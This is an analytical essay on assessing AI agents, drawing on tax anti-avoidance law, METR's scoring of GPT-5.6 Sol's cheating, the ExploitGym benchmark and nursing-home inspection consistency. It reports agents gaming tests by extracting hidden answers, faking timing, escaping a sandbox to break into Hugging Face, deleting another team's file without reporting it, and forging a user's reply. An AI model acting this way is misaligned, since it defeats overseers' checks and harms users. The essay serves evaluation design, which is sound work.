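HMRC's newest service, the Advance Tax Certainty Service, opened on 1 July 2026. According to DWF's *HMRC's new Advance Tax Certainty Service* (2026), it gives binding clearances for investment projects with at least £1 billion of qualifying spending. HMRC's *Advance tax certainty service* (2026) says applicants can discuss the project at an early meeting, and that HMRC aims to decide within 90 days of a formal application. Grant Thornton's *Consultation on advance certainty for major investment projects* describes the government's proposal that a clearance would bind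 HMRC only if the applicant had disclosed the facts fully and accurately.

HMRC gives more guarded answers on rules that depend on a taxpayer's purpose. KPMG's *UK* (2026) notes that a project may obtain only a "low-risk" view on certain rules about companies' reasons for borrowing. A tax authority can confirm what follows from a set of documents more easily than it can confirm in advance why somebody will act. An assessor ruling on its anti-avoidance clause has the same difficulty, which is another reason to base the clause on effects.

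AI developers also can't describe all the relevant facts in advance. A developer can specify that its agent will stop every hour and send the user a report, but can't promise what the model will write. The assessor could rule that this design satisfies the one-hour limit if the reports accurately describe what the agent has done and plans to do next. If the reports turned out to be misleading, the ruling wouldn't protect the developer.

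Speed also matters, because a developer that updates its agent every month will have released three updates by the time a 90-day answer arrives. If only the largest companies can get rulings, as with the £1 billion minimum, start-ups will face more uncertainty than their bigger competitors. An assessor can reduce both problems by giving short answers to narrow questions and publishing them without the developer's name.

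The assessor should rule only on designs that a developer plans to use. Otherwise, a developer could ask about reports of 200 words, then 100, then 50, to find the shortest one the assessor would accept.

### Disclosure and Weisbach's objection

An assessor can't write rules against exploits it has never heard of, but a developer may see many of them during training. Tax authorities have a similar problem with avoidance schemes, and several require people to report them. Since 2004, Britain has required promoters, and sometimes users, to report schemes with certain warning signs, so that HMRC can investigate and the government can change the law.

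Failing to report can be expensive. According to RPC's *Tax Bites* (2026), HMRC has been able to impose penalties under the regime without first applying to a tribunal since 18 March 2026. Reporting has costs too, because HMRC can require users of a notifiable scheme to pay the disputed tax before a court decides whether the scheme works, as AAT Comment explains.

Weisbach (2001), in *The Failure of Disclosure as an Approach to Shelters*, argues that disclosure and penalties alone will not stop tax avoidance. He is replying to Peter Canellos, a tax lawyer who thought most shelters were legally worthless and survived only because the authorities rarely found them. On that view, disclosure would be enough, because courts would strike down any scheme they saw.

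Weisbach disagrees, because courts had upheld many schemes whose only real purpose was to save tax. In *Chamberlin v. Commissioner* (1953), for instance, a company gave its shareholders tax-free preferred shares. Two days later they sold almost all of them to two insurance companies, which expected the company to buy the shares back within seven years. The shareholders had in effect received cash from their company and paid tax on it at the lower capital-gains rate. The court allowed the scheme, and Congress had to change the law. More disclosure wouldn't have helped the government win, because the scheme was lawful.

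Weisbach also doubts that shelters are hard to find. Public companies like schemes that produce losses for tax but not in their published accounts, and the difference already appears on a schedule in their tax returns. Disclosure therefore mainly helps policymakers learn about new schemes sooner. But closing schemes one at a time creates demand for the next one and complicates the law for everyone else. Weisbach concludes that rules need a strong, general anti-avoidance standard over them.

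An assessor could fall behind in the same way. Suppose the assessor takes 14 days to close each exploit after learning of it, and agents find a new one two days after each fix. An exploit will then be available for 14 days out of every 16, or 87.5 per cent of the time, even if developers report every exploit immediately. Disclosure works much better with an anti-avoidance clause, because the assessor can deny credit for the exploit while working on the fix.

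Weisbach's evidence about courts is a list of cases that the government lost, many of them decisions that Weisbach concedes are debatable. The list doesn't show how often courts get such cases wrong. In the Supreme Court cases that Blank and Staudt later studied, the government won more often than it lost. After 2001, Congress also wrote the economic substance doctrine into statute.

An assessor has a stronger reason than a tax authority to offer safe harbours and rulings alongside its clause. Weisbach argues that businesses can live with uncertainty, since they already cope with uncertain weather and the duty to take reasonable care. He also sees little loss if a strong clause deters some harmless tax planning, because most tax planning is wasteful anyway. His argument needs more caution when applied to AI agents, because developers need to experiment to make agents safer, and users lose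 something useful if a vague clause discourages an unusual but safe design.

### How this could work for a developer

Suppose the developer of the restarting agent asks for a ruling before the test. The assessor replies within ten working days that an agent may restart without approval if it stops all activity, gives the user an accurate report and waits for a reply. The assessor also publishes the answer as an example. The developer can build the agent knowing that the assessor will not treat this design as gaming.

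During training, the developer discovers that the agent can pass the assessor's check by sending the reply from the user's account. The developer has to disclose this even if it has trained its own agent not to use this exploit, because other agents might find it. The duty to disclose should cover any known way to pass a check without serving the criterion's purpose, including exploits found by the developer's contractors. The assessor keeps the details confidential until it has fixed the check, then publishes them so that outsiders can look for the exploit in earlier results.

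As with other choices made inside the company, a developer that promptly discloses an exploit should lose only the credit that depended on it, and one that knowingly conceals an exploit should face a heavier penalty.

Any new rule should apply only to assessments that begin after its publication. Britain's GAAR similarly covers only arrangements made on or after the day the 2013 Act passed. According to S&W's *Tax update August 2026* (2026), the Court of Appeal in July 2026 rejected HMRC's attempt to defeat an older inheritance tax scheme by interpreting the law according to its purpose. The judge noted that the newer rules could now counteract such schemes, but they came too late to apply to this one.

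Britain's loan charge shows that applying a rule further into the past can lead to a long dispute. In 2017 Parliament imposed a new tax liability on outstanding loans from schemes that had disguised people's pay as loans. The dispute had lasted for years when the government commissioned another independent review. HM Treasury's *Loan Charge Review 2025 Government Response* (2025) explains that the review was meant to bring the matter to a close and ensure fairness for those affected.

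However, prospective rules shouldn't force an assessor to leave a dangerous agent in use. If an earlier pass turns out to depend on a serious exploit, the assessor can suspend the approval and require a new test, but it shouldn't say the developer broke a rule that didn't exist at the time.

When the assessor denies credit, it should tell the developer in writing which action or design choice led to the decision, which purpose it defeated and why any ruling or safe harbour did not apply. The developer could appeal to people who took no part in the original decision. In Britain, HMRC's corrections under the GAAR have no effect until HMRC has completed the required procedure. But a potentially dangerous agent should stay suspended during the appeal, so the appeal needs a short deadline.

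These limits could follow the model anti-avoidance clause as a second paragraph:

> The assessor must prove the facts that give rise to the presumption. It will not use this clause against conduct covered by a published safe harbour or by a ruling given on full and accurate facts. New rules and interpretations apply only to later assessments, but the assessor may suspend an approval to prevent serious harm. It may impose a penalty only if nobody could reasonably have regarded the conduct as reasonable.

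The first sentence prevents the presumption from shifting too much of the burden onto the developer. For example, the assessor would first have to show from the transcript that the agent wrote the user's reply itself. The developer would then have to explain why the pass should count.

### What American law would require of a public assessor

Private evaluators in the United States can adopt most of these procedures by contract, but a federal agency would first need the legal power to approve or reject AI agents. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency takes on a power of great economic or political significance.

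The Administrative Procedure Act would then generally require the agency to publish a proposal, consider public comments, explain its decision and wait at least 30 days before any binding rules, including an anti-avoidance clause, took effect. The agency could skip the comments if it had good cause, such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly. Under *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), it couldn't make retroactive rules unless Congress had clearly allowed them.

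An agency can also develop some policy through individual decisions. The Supreme Court accepted this in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), recognising that an agency can't foresee every problem. An agency could therefore deal with a new exploit in the first case where it appears, though a developer facing a penalty could still argue that it lacked fair notice. The Administrative Procedure Act also lets agencies issue declaratory orders to remove uncertainty, and these could serve as binding advance rulings.

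If the agency denied a developer's written application for approval, it would have to give the developer prompt notice and a brief statement of its reasons. If the developer went to court, the judges would ask whether the agency had acted arbitrarily, and would consider only the reasons it gave at the time, not better ones its lawyers thought of later. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reasonable reading. Congress would therefore need to state the purposes of the approval scheme carefully, or give the agency explicit discretion to define terms such as "unreasonable risk".

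Before taking away an existing licence, the agency must usually give written warning and a chance to comply, but it can act sooner if the violation was wilful or public safety requires it. Mark and Scher consider the constitutional due process risks of an approval scheme negligible, but advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For example, if approval covers only one version of an agent, the developer has a weaker claim to keep selling an updated version while the agency tests it.

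Mark and Scher are more worried that these procedures will be too slow for AI. An agency could save time by adopting the anti-avoidance clause and the appeal process once, through public comment, and then handling new exploits through rulings and individual decisions. It would still have to go back to public comment to turn those decisions into a binding rule.

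## Scoring a run that meets the wording by a forbidden route

Even with a good anti-avoidance clause, an assessor has to go through individual runs and decide what each is worth. A doubtful run calls for four steps:

1. Find it among the hundreds or thousands of runs in the test.
2. Decide whether the agent gamed the criterion or solved the task in an unexpected way.
3. Decide how the run counts towards the result.
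4. Report the result so that readers can see how much it depends on that decision.

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change their results. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimates of the model's ability from the same runs differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how it counted the cheating.

### What a time horizon measures

METR expresses an agent's ability as a 50 per cent time horizon, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR hires professionals and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success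 to the length of the task:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the agent should succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

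Time horizons are also an uneven measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

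### Finding the doubtful runs

A full evaluation produces about 1,000 runs. METR flags suspicious ones with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any score changes.

Evaluators have good reason to search for gaming with more than one method. In 2025, METR searched one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the outputs. The inspection found three cases of gaming and the language model found four. Two of these were the same, making five in all. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two overlapping counts by multiplying them and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so both methods together may have missed one case. The numbers are tiny, and subtle cheating probably escapes both methods, so the real total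 could easily be higher.

Inspecting high scores doesn't work on tasks scored only pass or fail, because a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest solution. Both methods also raised many false alarms, so METR had people review whatever they flagged.

### Deciding whether it was gaming

Under METR's definition, which is close to CAISI's and AISI's, an agent cheats when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task disallows. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs clearly meet this definition. In one, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

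Other runs are harder to classify. In one group of programming tasks from 2025, agents often assumed that the answers were stored within reach and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. METR counted this as gaming because it looked like a habit the model had picked up in training, though it admitted that this wasn't clearly cheating. An assessor who records attempts separately from passes doesn't have to decide whether it was. The agent gained nothing from looking, so its score can stand, but the attempt still belongs in a report on its conduct.

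A reviewer can also clear a run too quickly. peralice at first thought some flags on runs by Claude Fable 5.2 were grader errors, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the code differed from those the model had reported, and that the difference changed what the solution did. Before overruling a flag, a reviewer should compare the agent's account with its code and the outcome.

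METR expects these decisions to get harder. A reviewer often needs to know the subject well to tell a clever optimisation from a trick that works only on the test.

### Counting the same runs in three ways

METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It calculated the model's time horizon under three treatments.

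| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Beyond 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent attempts a long task six times. It succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats to get a passing score in the other three attempts. Its success rate is 17 per cent if the cheats count as failures, 33 per cent if the assessor discards them and 67 per cent if they count as successes.

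Counting the three cheats as failures assumes that the agent would have failed all three runs if it couldn't cheat, and counting them as successes assumes it would have passed them all. Its honest success rate in the six runs must lie between the two results.

Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well in those runs as in the others. That is doubtful, because Thaman found that agents cheat more on harder tasks. Discarding runs also removes most of the assessor's evidence where it is needed most. If an agent cheats in all six runs of a task, the assessor has no data for that task. METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of its interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

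These uncertainties are unusually large even for this measure. With the cheating runs discarded, the upper end of the range for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 160 times the estimate, whereas in January METR (2026) had put its historical margin of error at a factor of about two in each direction. METR (2026) also reported that a modelling mistake, corrected in March, had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about 20 per cent.

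METR endorsed none of the three figures. The estimate of more than 270 hours was far outside the range its tasks can measure, and discarding the runs left too little data. The 11.3-hour figure was within that range, but METR couldn't consider it robust because it depended so heavily on one scoring decision. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview had achieved at least 16 hours, so OpenAI's newest model was either behind it or far ahead of it, depending on how the runs were treated.

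### What METR relied on instead

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, that it would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

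This was a reasonable approach, but neither source is very strong. The company under assessment supplied the scores, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may also cheat on other benchmarks. The trend is a good reason to expect a new model to be ordinary, but it supports the same expectation for a model that has jumped far ahead, which is the case an assessor most needs to catch.

Cheating is only one reason why METR, which once reached its verdicts largely by formula, now depends on this sort of evidence and a good deal of discretion. Earlier in June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It again used the trend and a little information from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2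 mainly on one demanding machine learning task, a questionnaire filled in by Anthropic and an interview with a researcher.

Later that month METR published new measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The tasks now include some that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. An agent can't pass a task like that by finding a bug in a scoring program, but people have to decide what "useful" means.

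METR was also somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and that OpenAI detected incidents in its own use of the model and told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An assessor therefore shouldn't reward a fall in detected cheating without checking that its detection still works, for example by planting known cheats among the transcripts.

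### A bright-line test followed by a test of substance

An assessor can score each run twice and publish both results rather than choose one treatment. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real security flaws. In each task, the agent is given one known flaw in an isolated copy of some software and must turn the flaw into a working attack.

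The bright-line test is whether the agent submits the correct "flag", a secret string that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. A program can check this. A second agent then reads the transcript and files and judges whether the attack used the flaw in the task. A run counts as a success only if it passes both tests.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Flags captured by another route |
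|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The test of substance removed 43 per cent of GPT-5.5's flags and 31 per cent of Mythos Preview's. It also changed how the models compared. Claude Opus 4.6 captured twice as many flags as Gemini 3.1 Pro but had only three more successes.

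Wang and colleagues regard the flags captured by other routes as evidence of capability. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw near the one it was given. Less often, it decided that the given flaw was unusable and looked for another. An agent that can find flaws itself may be more dangerous than one that can only use a flaw it is given.

They still use successes as their main measure because real software often has several flaws, some easier to exploit, and agents may already know about flaws in older versions. Giving every agent the same target flaw also makes comparisons fairer and helps defenders judge how serious that flaw is. A maintainer deciding which flaw to repair first needs the number of successes, but someone deciding whether to release a model would learn more from the flags, after checking how many of the other routes were already public.

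#### How well the judges performed

The test of substance depends on how accurate its judges are. Wang and colleagues used two, one based on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6, and compared them with two human experts who had independently labelled 59 runs. They left out one run because both experts were unsure about it. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the experts on all 58 others, and the Claude judge matched them on 56. Both of the Claude judge's mistakes were to accept an attack that had used an unrelated flaw.

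This is a good result, although a judge with a 5 per cent error rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting all 58 right. The two judges agreed on 294 of the 313 runs in the main experiment, and people decided the remaining 19. That procedure catches a mistake only if the judges disagree. To catch mistakes they share, an assessor would also have to check a sample of the runs on which they agree.

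The experiments on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 used only the Claude judge, which had wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 unrelated attacks in the expert sample. If it erred at the same rate here, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should have been counted as unrelated attacks. Mythos Preview would still lead, but a smaller gap between models could depend on which judge scored the runs.

### Why the cautious score depends on what is tested

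Counting every cheat as a failure is right when a test measures how an agent behaves, but wrong when it measures whether the agent can do something dangerous. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent passes honestly 40 times, passes by cheating 30 times and fails 30 times. Counting the cheats as failures gives a pass rate of 40%, which may understate what the agent can do.

| What a pass is meant to show | Pass rate if cheats count as failures | Pass rate if cheats count as passes | Cautious treatment |
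|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a dangerous ability | 40% | 70% | Count them as passes |
| The agent behaves safely | 40% | 70% | Count them as failures |

In a test of dangerous ability, counting cheats as failures makes the agent look less capable than it may be. METR's usual treatment gave GPT-5.6 Sol the lowest of three time horizons, so a regulator applying a capability limit to that figure would have used the least cautious of the three. Counting cheats as passes in a test of conduct makes the agent look safer than it is.

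The tax doctrines don't help here, because tax avoidance always lowers the bill, so a court that disregards a contrived step always takes a benefit away from the taxpayer. But a developer that wants its model to stay below a danger threshold benefits from a low score. An assessor that automatically denied credit for every cheat would give the developer the result it wanted, and the developer could even gain by not correcting the model's tendency to cheat. The same developer would want cheats to count as passes when it advertised the model to customers.

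Counting cheats as passes can also go too far, because not every cheat requires the ability under test. An agent that looks up a published answer to a hacking puzzle has shown only that it can use a search engine. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code, it showed some skill at getting round restrictions, but did not show that it could complete a software project that would take a person 270 hours. The assessor should work out what abilities the cheat required and record the run as evidence of those. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an extreme case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in was strong evidence of their skill, even though any answers they found would not have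 been.

Conduct tests are simpler in this respect, because they measure the cheating itself. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched one in December 2026 that puts models through 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it. The agent did free up the space, so it could have passed a test of ability alone.

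GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct was likewise easier to measure than its ability. Transformer reports that in about 1 in 400 of OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Deciding what a reasonable user would object to takes judgment, but once the assessor has decided, there is only one sensible way to count the run.

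An assessor interested in both what an agent can do and how it behaves should give every run a separate mark for each.

### Three runs under the model clause

Under the model clause, the assessor presumes that a pass defeats the criterion's purpose if the pass depends on a false report or on steps that helped neither the task nor safety.

In METR's 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program to do a calculation quickly. Its program found the answer the scoring system had already worked out, returned it, and tampered with the timing so that it appeared to finish almost instantly. The program never did the calculation it appeared to have done, so the presumption applies. The developer could try to rebut it by arguing that the instructions asked only for speed, but the test's published purpose would be to find out whether o3 can write fast code. The run earns no credit as evidence of programming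 ability, and it fails on conduct. The assessor should still record that o3 found a weakness in the scoring system, because finding such weaknesses is a real and possibly dangerous skill.

Suppose an agent finds an inventive way to speed up a program that plans delivery routes. The task's author expected it to rewrite the slowest part, but the agent notices that the program calculates the same distances thousands of times and makes it store each distance after the first calculation. The program now runs 20 times faster, and the monitor flags the run because the score is so high.

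The agent has reported its change accurately, and the change would be just as useful if nobody were scoring it. The presumption doesn't apply, and nothing else suggests that the solution defeats the purpose, so the run earns full credit. The reviewer can confirm this by trying the program on towns that weren't in the test. If the agent had calculated the test towns' distances before timing began, the program would lose its advantage on new towns, and the run should get no credit.

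One of METR's tasks told agents to build a small language model using only a short list of permitted operations. Many agents used forbidden ones and got very high scores because the scorer often missed this. METR couldn't tell whether the agents had learned to ignore such restrictions or had forgotten the instruction, so it left the task out of its count of gaming.

The presumption is not much use here, because the forbidden operations contributed to the result and the agent may never have claimed to have avoided them. The assessor has to rely on the published purpose. If the purpose is to see whether an agent can manage without its usual tools, the run fails to show that and earns no credit, whether or not the agent forgot the restriction. If the purpose is only to see whether the agent can build a working language model, the restriction matters much less to the ability score, and the developer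 has a fair argument for keeping the credit.

The run fails on conduct under either purpose. An agent that forgets a restriction leaves its principal in much the same position as one that ignores it. But the remedy may differ, so the assessor could repeat the task with a reminder halfway through. If the violations stop, forgetting becomes the more likely explanation, though a reminder might also deter an agent that knew what it was doing. Without better evidence, the assessor should record a broken instruction and not accuse the developer of gaming.

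### Reporting the result

METR published the estimates under all three treatments, explained what it counted as cheating and said that none of the figures was robust. This is much more informative than a single time horizon of 11.3 hours would have been.

An assessor applying a threshold can also check whether the treatment of cheating changes the verdict. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once its model's time horizon passes 4 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is above that limit under every treatment, and so are both of the intervals METR gave, so the way cheating is scored makes no difference. If the limit were 50 hours, counting cheats as failures would put the model below it, and either of the other treatments would put it above. The assessor should then report that the result is inconclusive, close the loopholes, and repeat the affected tasks. It should apply the safeguards until it has the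 new results, because the threshold concerns a dangerous ability.

The assessor should choose its main method for scoring cheats before the test and publish the numbers of honest passes, honest failures and cheats for each task. Readers who disagree with the method can then recalculate the result. If the assessor changes its method after seeing the scores, it should give both results and explain the change.

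Readers also need to know who could have altered the report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

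## Keeping discretionary judgments consistent

When a reviewer decides that a surprising run was gamed, the developer can fairly ask whether another reviewer would have decided the same way. People who have to apply hundreds of precise rules at once may disagree more than people who apply a few vague standards. This seems to have happened when American and Australian officials inspected nursing homes. Lawyers commonly expect precise rules to produce more consistent verdicts than open standards, and Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference for law students, recommends rules to anyone who wants predictability and certainty. This advice works for a host list, which a program can apply identically every time.

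### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of cases on which two assessors agree, but it can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two assessors score the same 100 runs. Both pass the same 70, both fail another 10, and each passes 10 that the other fails. They agree on 80 per cent of the runs.

Each assessor has passed 80 runs in total. If they had handed out those passes at random, they would both have passed a run 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both failed it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would therefore produce 68 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

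κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the same two assessors had both passed 40 runs, both failed 40 and disagreed on the other 20, with each passing ten of those, they would still have agreed on 80 per cent. But chance agreement would have been only 50 per cent, so kappa would have been 0.6.

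A safety assessor should also look at the failures separately. In the first example, each assessor failed 20 runs, but only 10 runs failed with both. A run that failed with one assessor therefore had an even chance of passing with the other.

### Thirty-one standards against a thousand rules

In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a "homelike environment". By 1986 American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules to check, and in most states they also checked state rules on the same visit, for a total of about a thousand. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) compared the consistency of inspectors' verdicts in the two countries. They had expected the Australian standards to be unreliable, and admit they were rather embarrassed by them when talking to American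 regulators.

The researchers tested the Australian standards in a sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the government's team of two or three, without discussing the standards with them. Both sides rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The researchers compared the ratings before the two sides conferred, after they conferred, and after the home responded.

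Agreement was high even on the vaguest standards. The two sides gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88 per cent of homes before conferring and 94 per cent afterwards. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) gives kappas of 0.77 to 0.89 for this standard, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. For the total score across all 31 standards, the reliability coefficient was 0.93 before conferring and 0.96 afterwards. The book calls these figures kappas too, but agreement on the total is easier to reach, since two inspectors can give the same total while faulting a home for different things.

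The homes' managers also seemed to understand the standards. When 410 directors of nursing rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors on 92 per cent of ratings on average. But they gave their ratings soon after an inspection, so some may have picked up hints of the inspectors' verdict.

For the American side, Braithwaite and Braithwaite relied on earlier studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

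| Where | Homes | Time between the two visits | Overlap between the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |

### How inspectors coped with too many rules

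Braithwaite and Braithwaite, whose research group watched 44 American inspections and 59 Australian ones, concluded that nobody could check a thousand rules. American inspectors looked for problems, then searched the rulebook for a rule to cite. One said of the state rules, "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly." The team leader then ticked "met" for the remaining rules, often without reading them. In one home, the food looked so bad that the team didn't have time to investigate it. The team marked every dietary rule as met and left the problem to a dietician, who came two weeks later and failed the home on many of the same rules.

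The number of citations also depended on how hard the inspectors searched. Tying a resident to a chair without good reason could break separate rules about restraint, doctors' orders, residents' choices and freedom of movement. Inspectors might cite one of these rules or several, depending on their general impression of the home and how hard it had been trying. Legislators had added rules to limit the inspectors' discretion, but each new rule gave inspectors another possible citation.

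An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards. It listed the positive and negative evidence for each, went back for more if it had too little, and explained every rating, including the favourable ones, to the home's managers.

The Australians also treated the residents' opinion as the one that counted. Two inspectors can agree on whether residents like their food even if they never agree on what good food is. An assessor of AI agents could apply the "reasonable principal" standard similarly, by asking a sample of real users whether they would have approved an action instead of asking reviewers for their own opinions.

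The American rules and checking procedures were also easier to game. When inspectors counted the residents at each activity, a manager could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the total. Braithwaite and colleagues describe a home that had to write goals into its residents' care plans and chose easy ones, such as limiting a resident's smoking in the bedroom to three days a week.

### What the comparison can't settle

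The Australian percentages count every rating on which the inspectors agreed, including "met", whereas the American ones cover only deficiencies. Suppose two teams each cite 20 of 500 rules, and five of those rules are the same. Only 14 per cent of the rules cited by either team were cited by both, yet the teams agree on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94 per cent. Kappa is about 0.22, which is a better guide than either percentage. Without kappas for the American inspections, nobody can say exactly how large the gap between the countries was.

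The timing differed too. NARA's *Interrater Reliability*, guidance for agencies that license care providers, warns against judging consistency by sending a second inspector shortly after the first, because conditions may change between visits. American teams agreed most when they visited together. But timing can't easily explain the Tennessee result. The homes had a day to fix problems before the second team arrived, yet that team found twice as many deficiencies as the first.

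A pilot study in Wisconsin avoids some of these difficulties. Five pairs of professionals visited nine homes and rated them on 11 criteria, with an average reliability of 0.78. This suggests that American inspectors could judge homes consistently when they had fewer things to judge. The pairs' ratings had no significant relationship with the number of deficiencies that official inspectors had found in the same homes.

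However, the Australian criteria were both fewer and vaguer than the American ones, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each difference mattered. A short list of precise rules might have produced more consistent judgments than either country's criteria. The Australian study also compared inspectors only within a state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected serious inconsistency between states. They accept that their conclusion about the two countries could be wrong.

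Consistent inspectors can also all miss the same problem. When American inspectors checked how staff gave out medicines, they often found error rates of 10 per cent or more, a problem that Australian inspectors consistently missed on ordinary visits. Reviewers of an AI agent could likewise agree perfectly because they had all read its final report and none had opened its code.

### When principles are more certain than rules

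John Braithwaite later developed a broader theory in *Rules and Principles* (2002), where "principles" are roughly what this field calls standards. He expects rules to give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and involves no large economic interests. When the conduct is complex, changing and financially important, he expects principles to give more certainty, because firms have the means and motive to exploit gaps between detailed rules. For such conduct, he thinks binding principles with non-binding rules beneath them work best, especially if regulators and firms discuss cases often enough to develop a shared understanding.

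The theory favours combining a host list with the "reasonable principal" standard. The nursing-home study supports only part of the theory, because it did not vary the amount of money at stake.

### AI models as interpreters

Using language models as graders may not solve these problems. A model can read a thousand rules without getting tired, but different models may read the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* tested this by having five open models judge whether chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic had published for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 per cent.

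One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to tell every model to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly or following its broad purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, models with no such instruction were usually the least consistent or close to it, but no single method worked best for every rule.

The other remedy was to reword the rule. The researchers had one model apply each rule using 12 methods of interpretation and measured how much the verdicts varied, on a scale where 0 means unanimity and 1 means an even split. A second model then proposed new wordings to reduce the variation. Scores for five rules fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 on conversations not used in the drafting.

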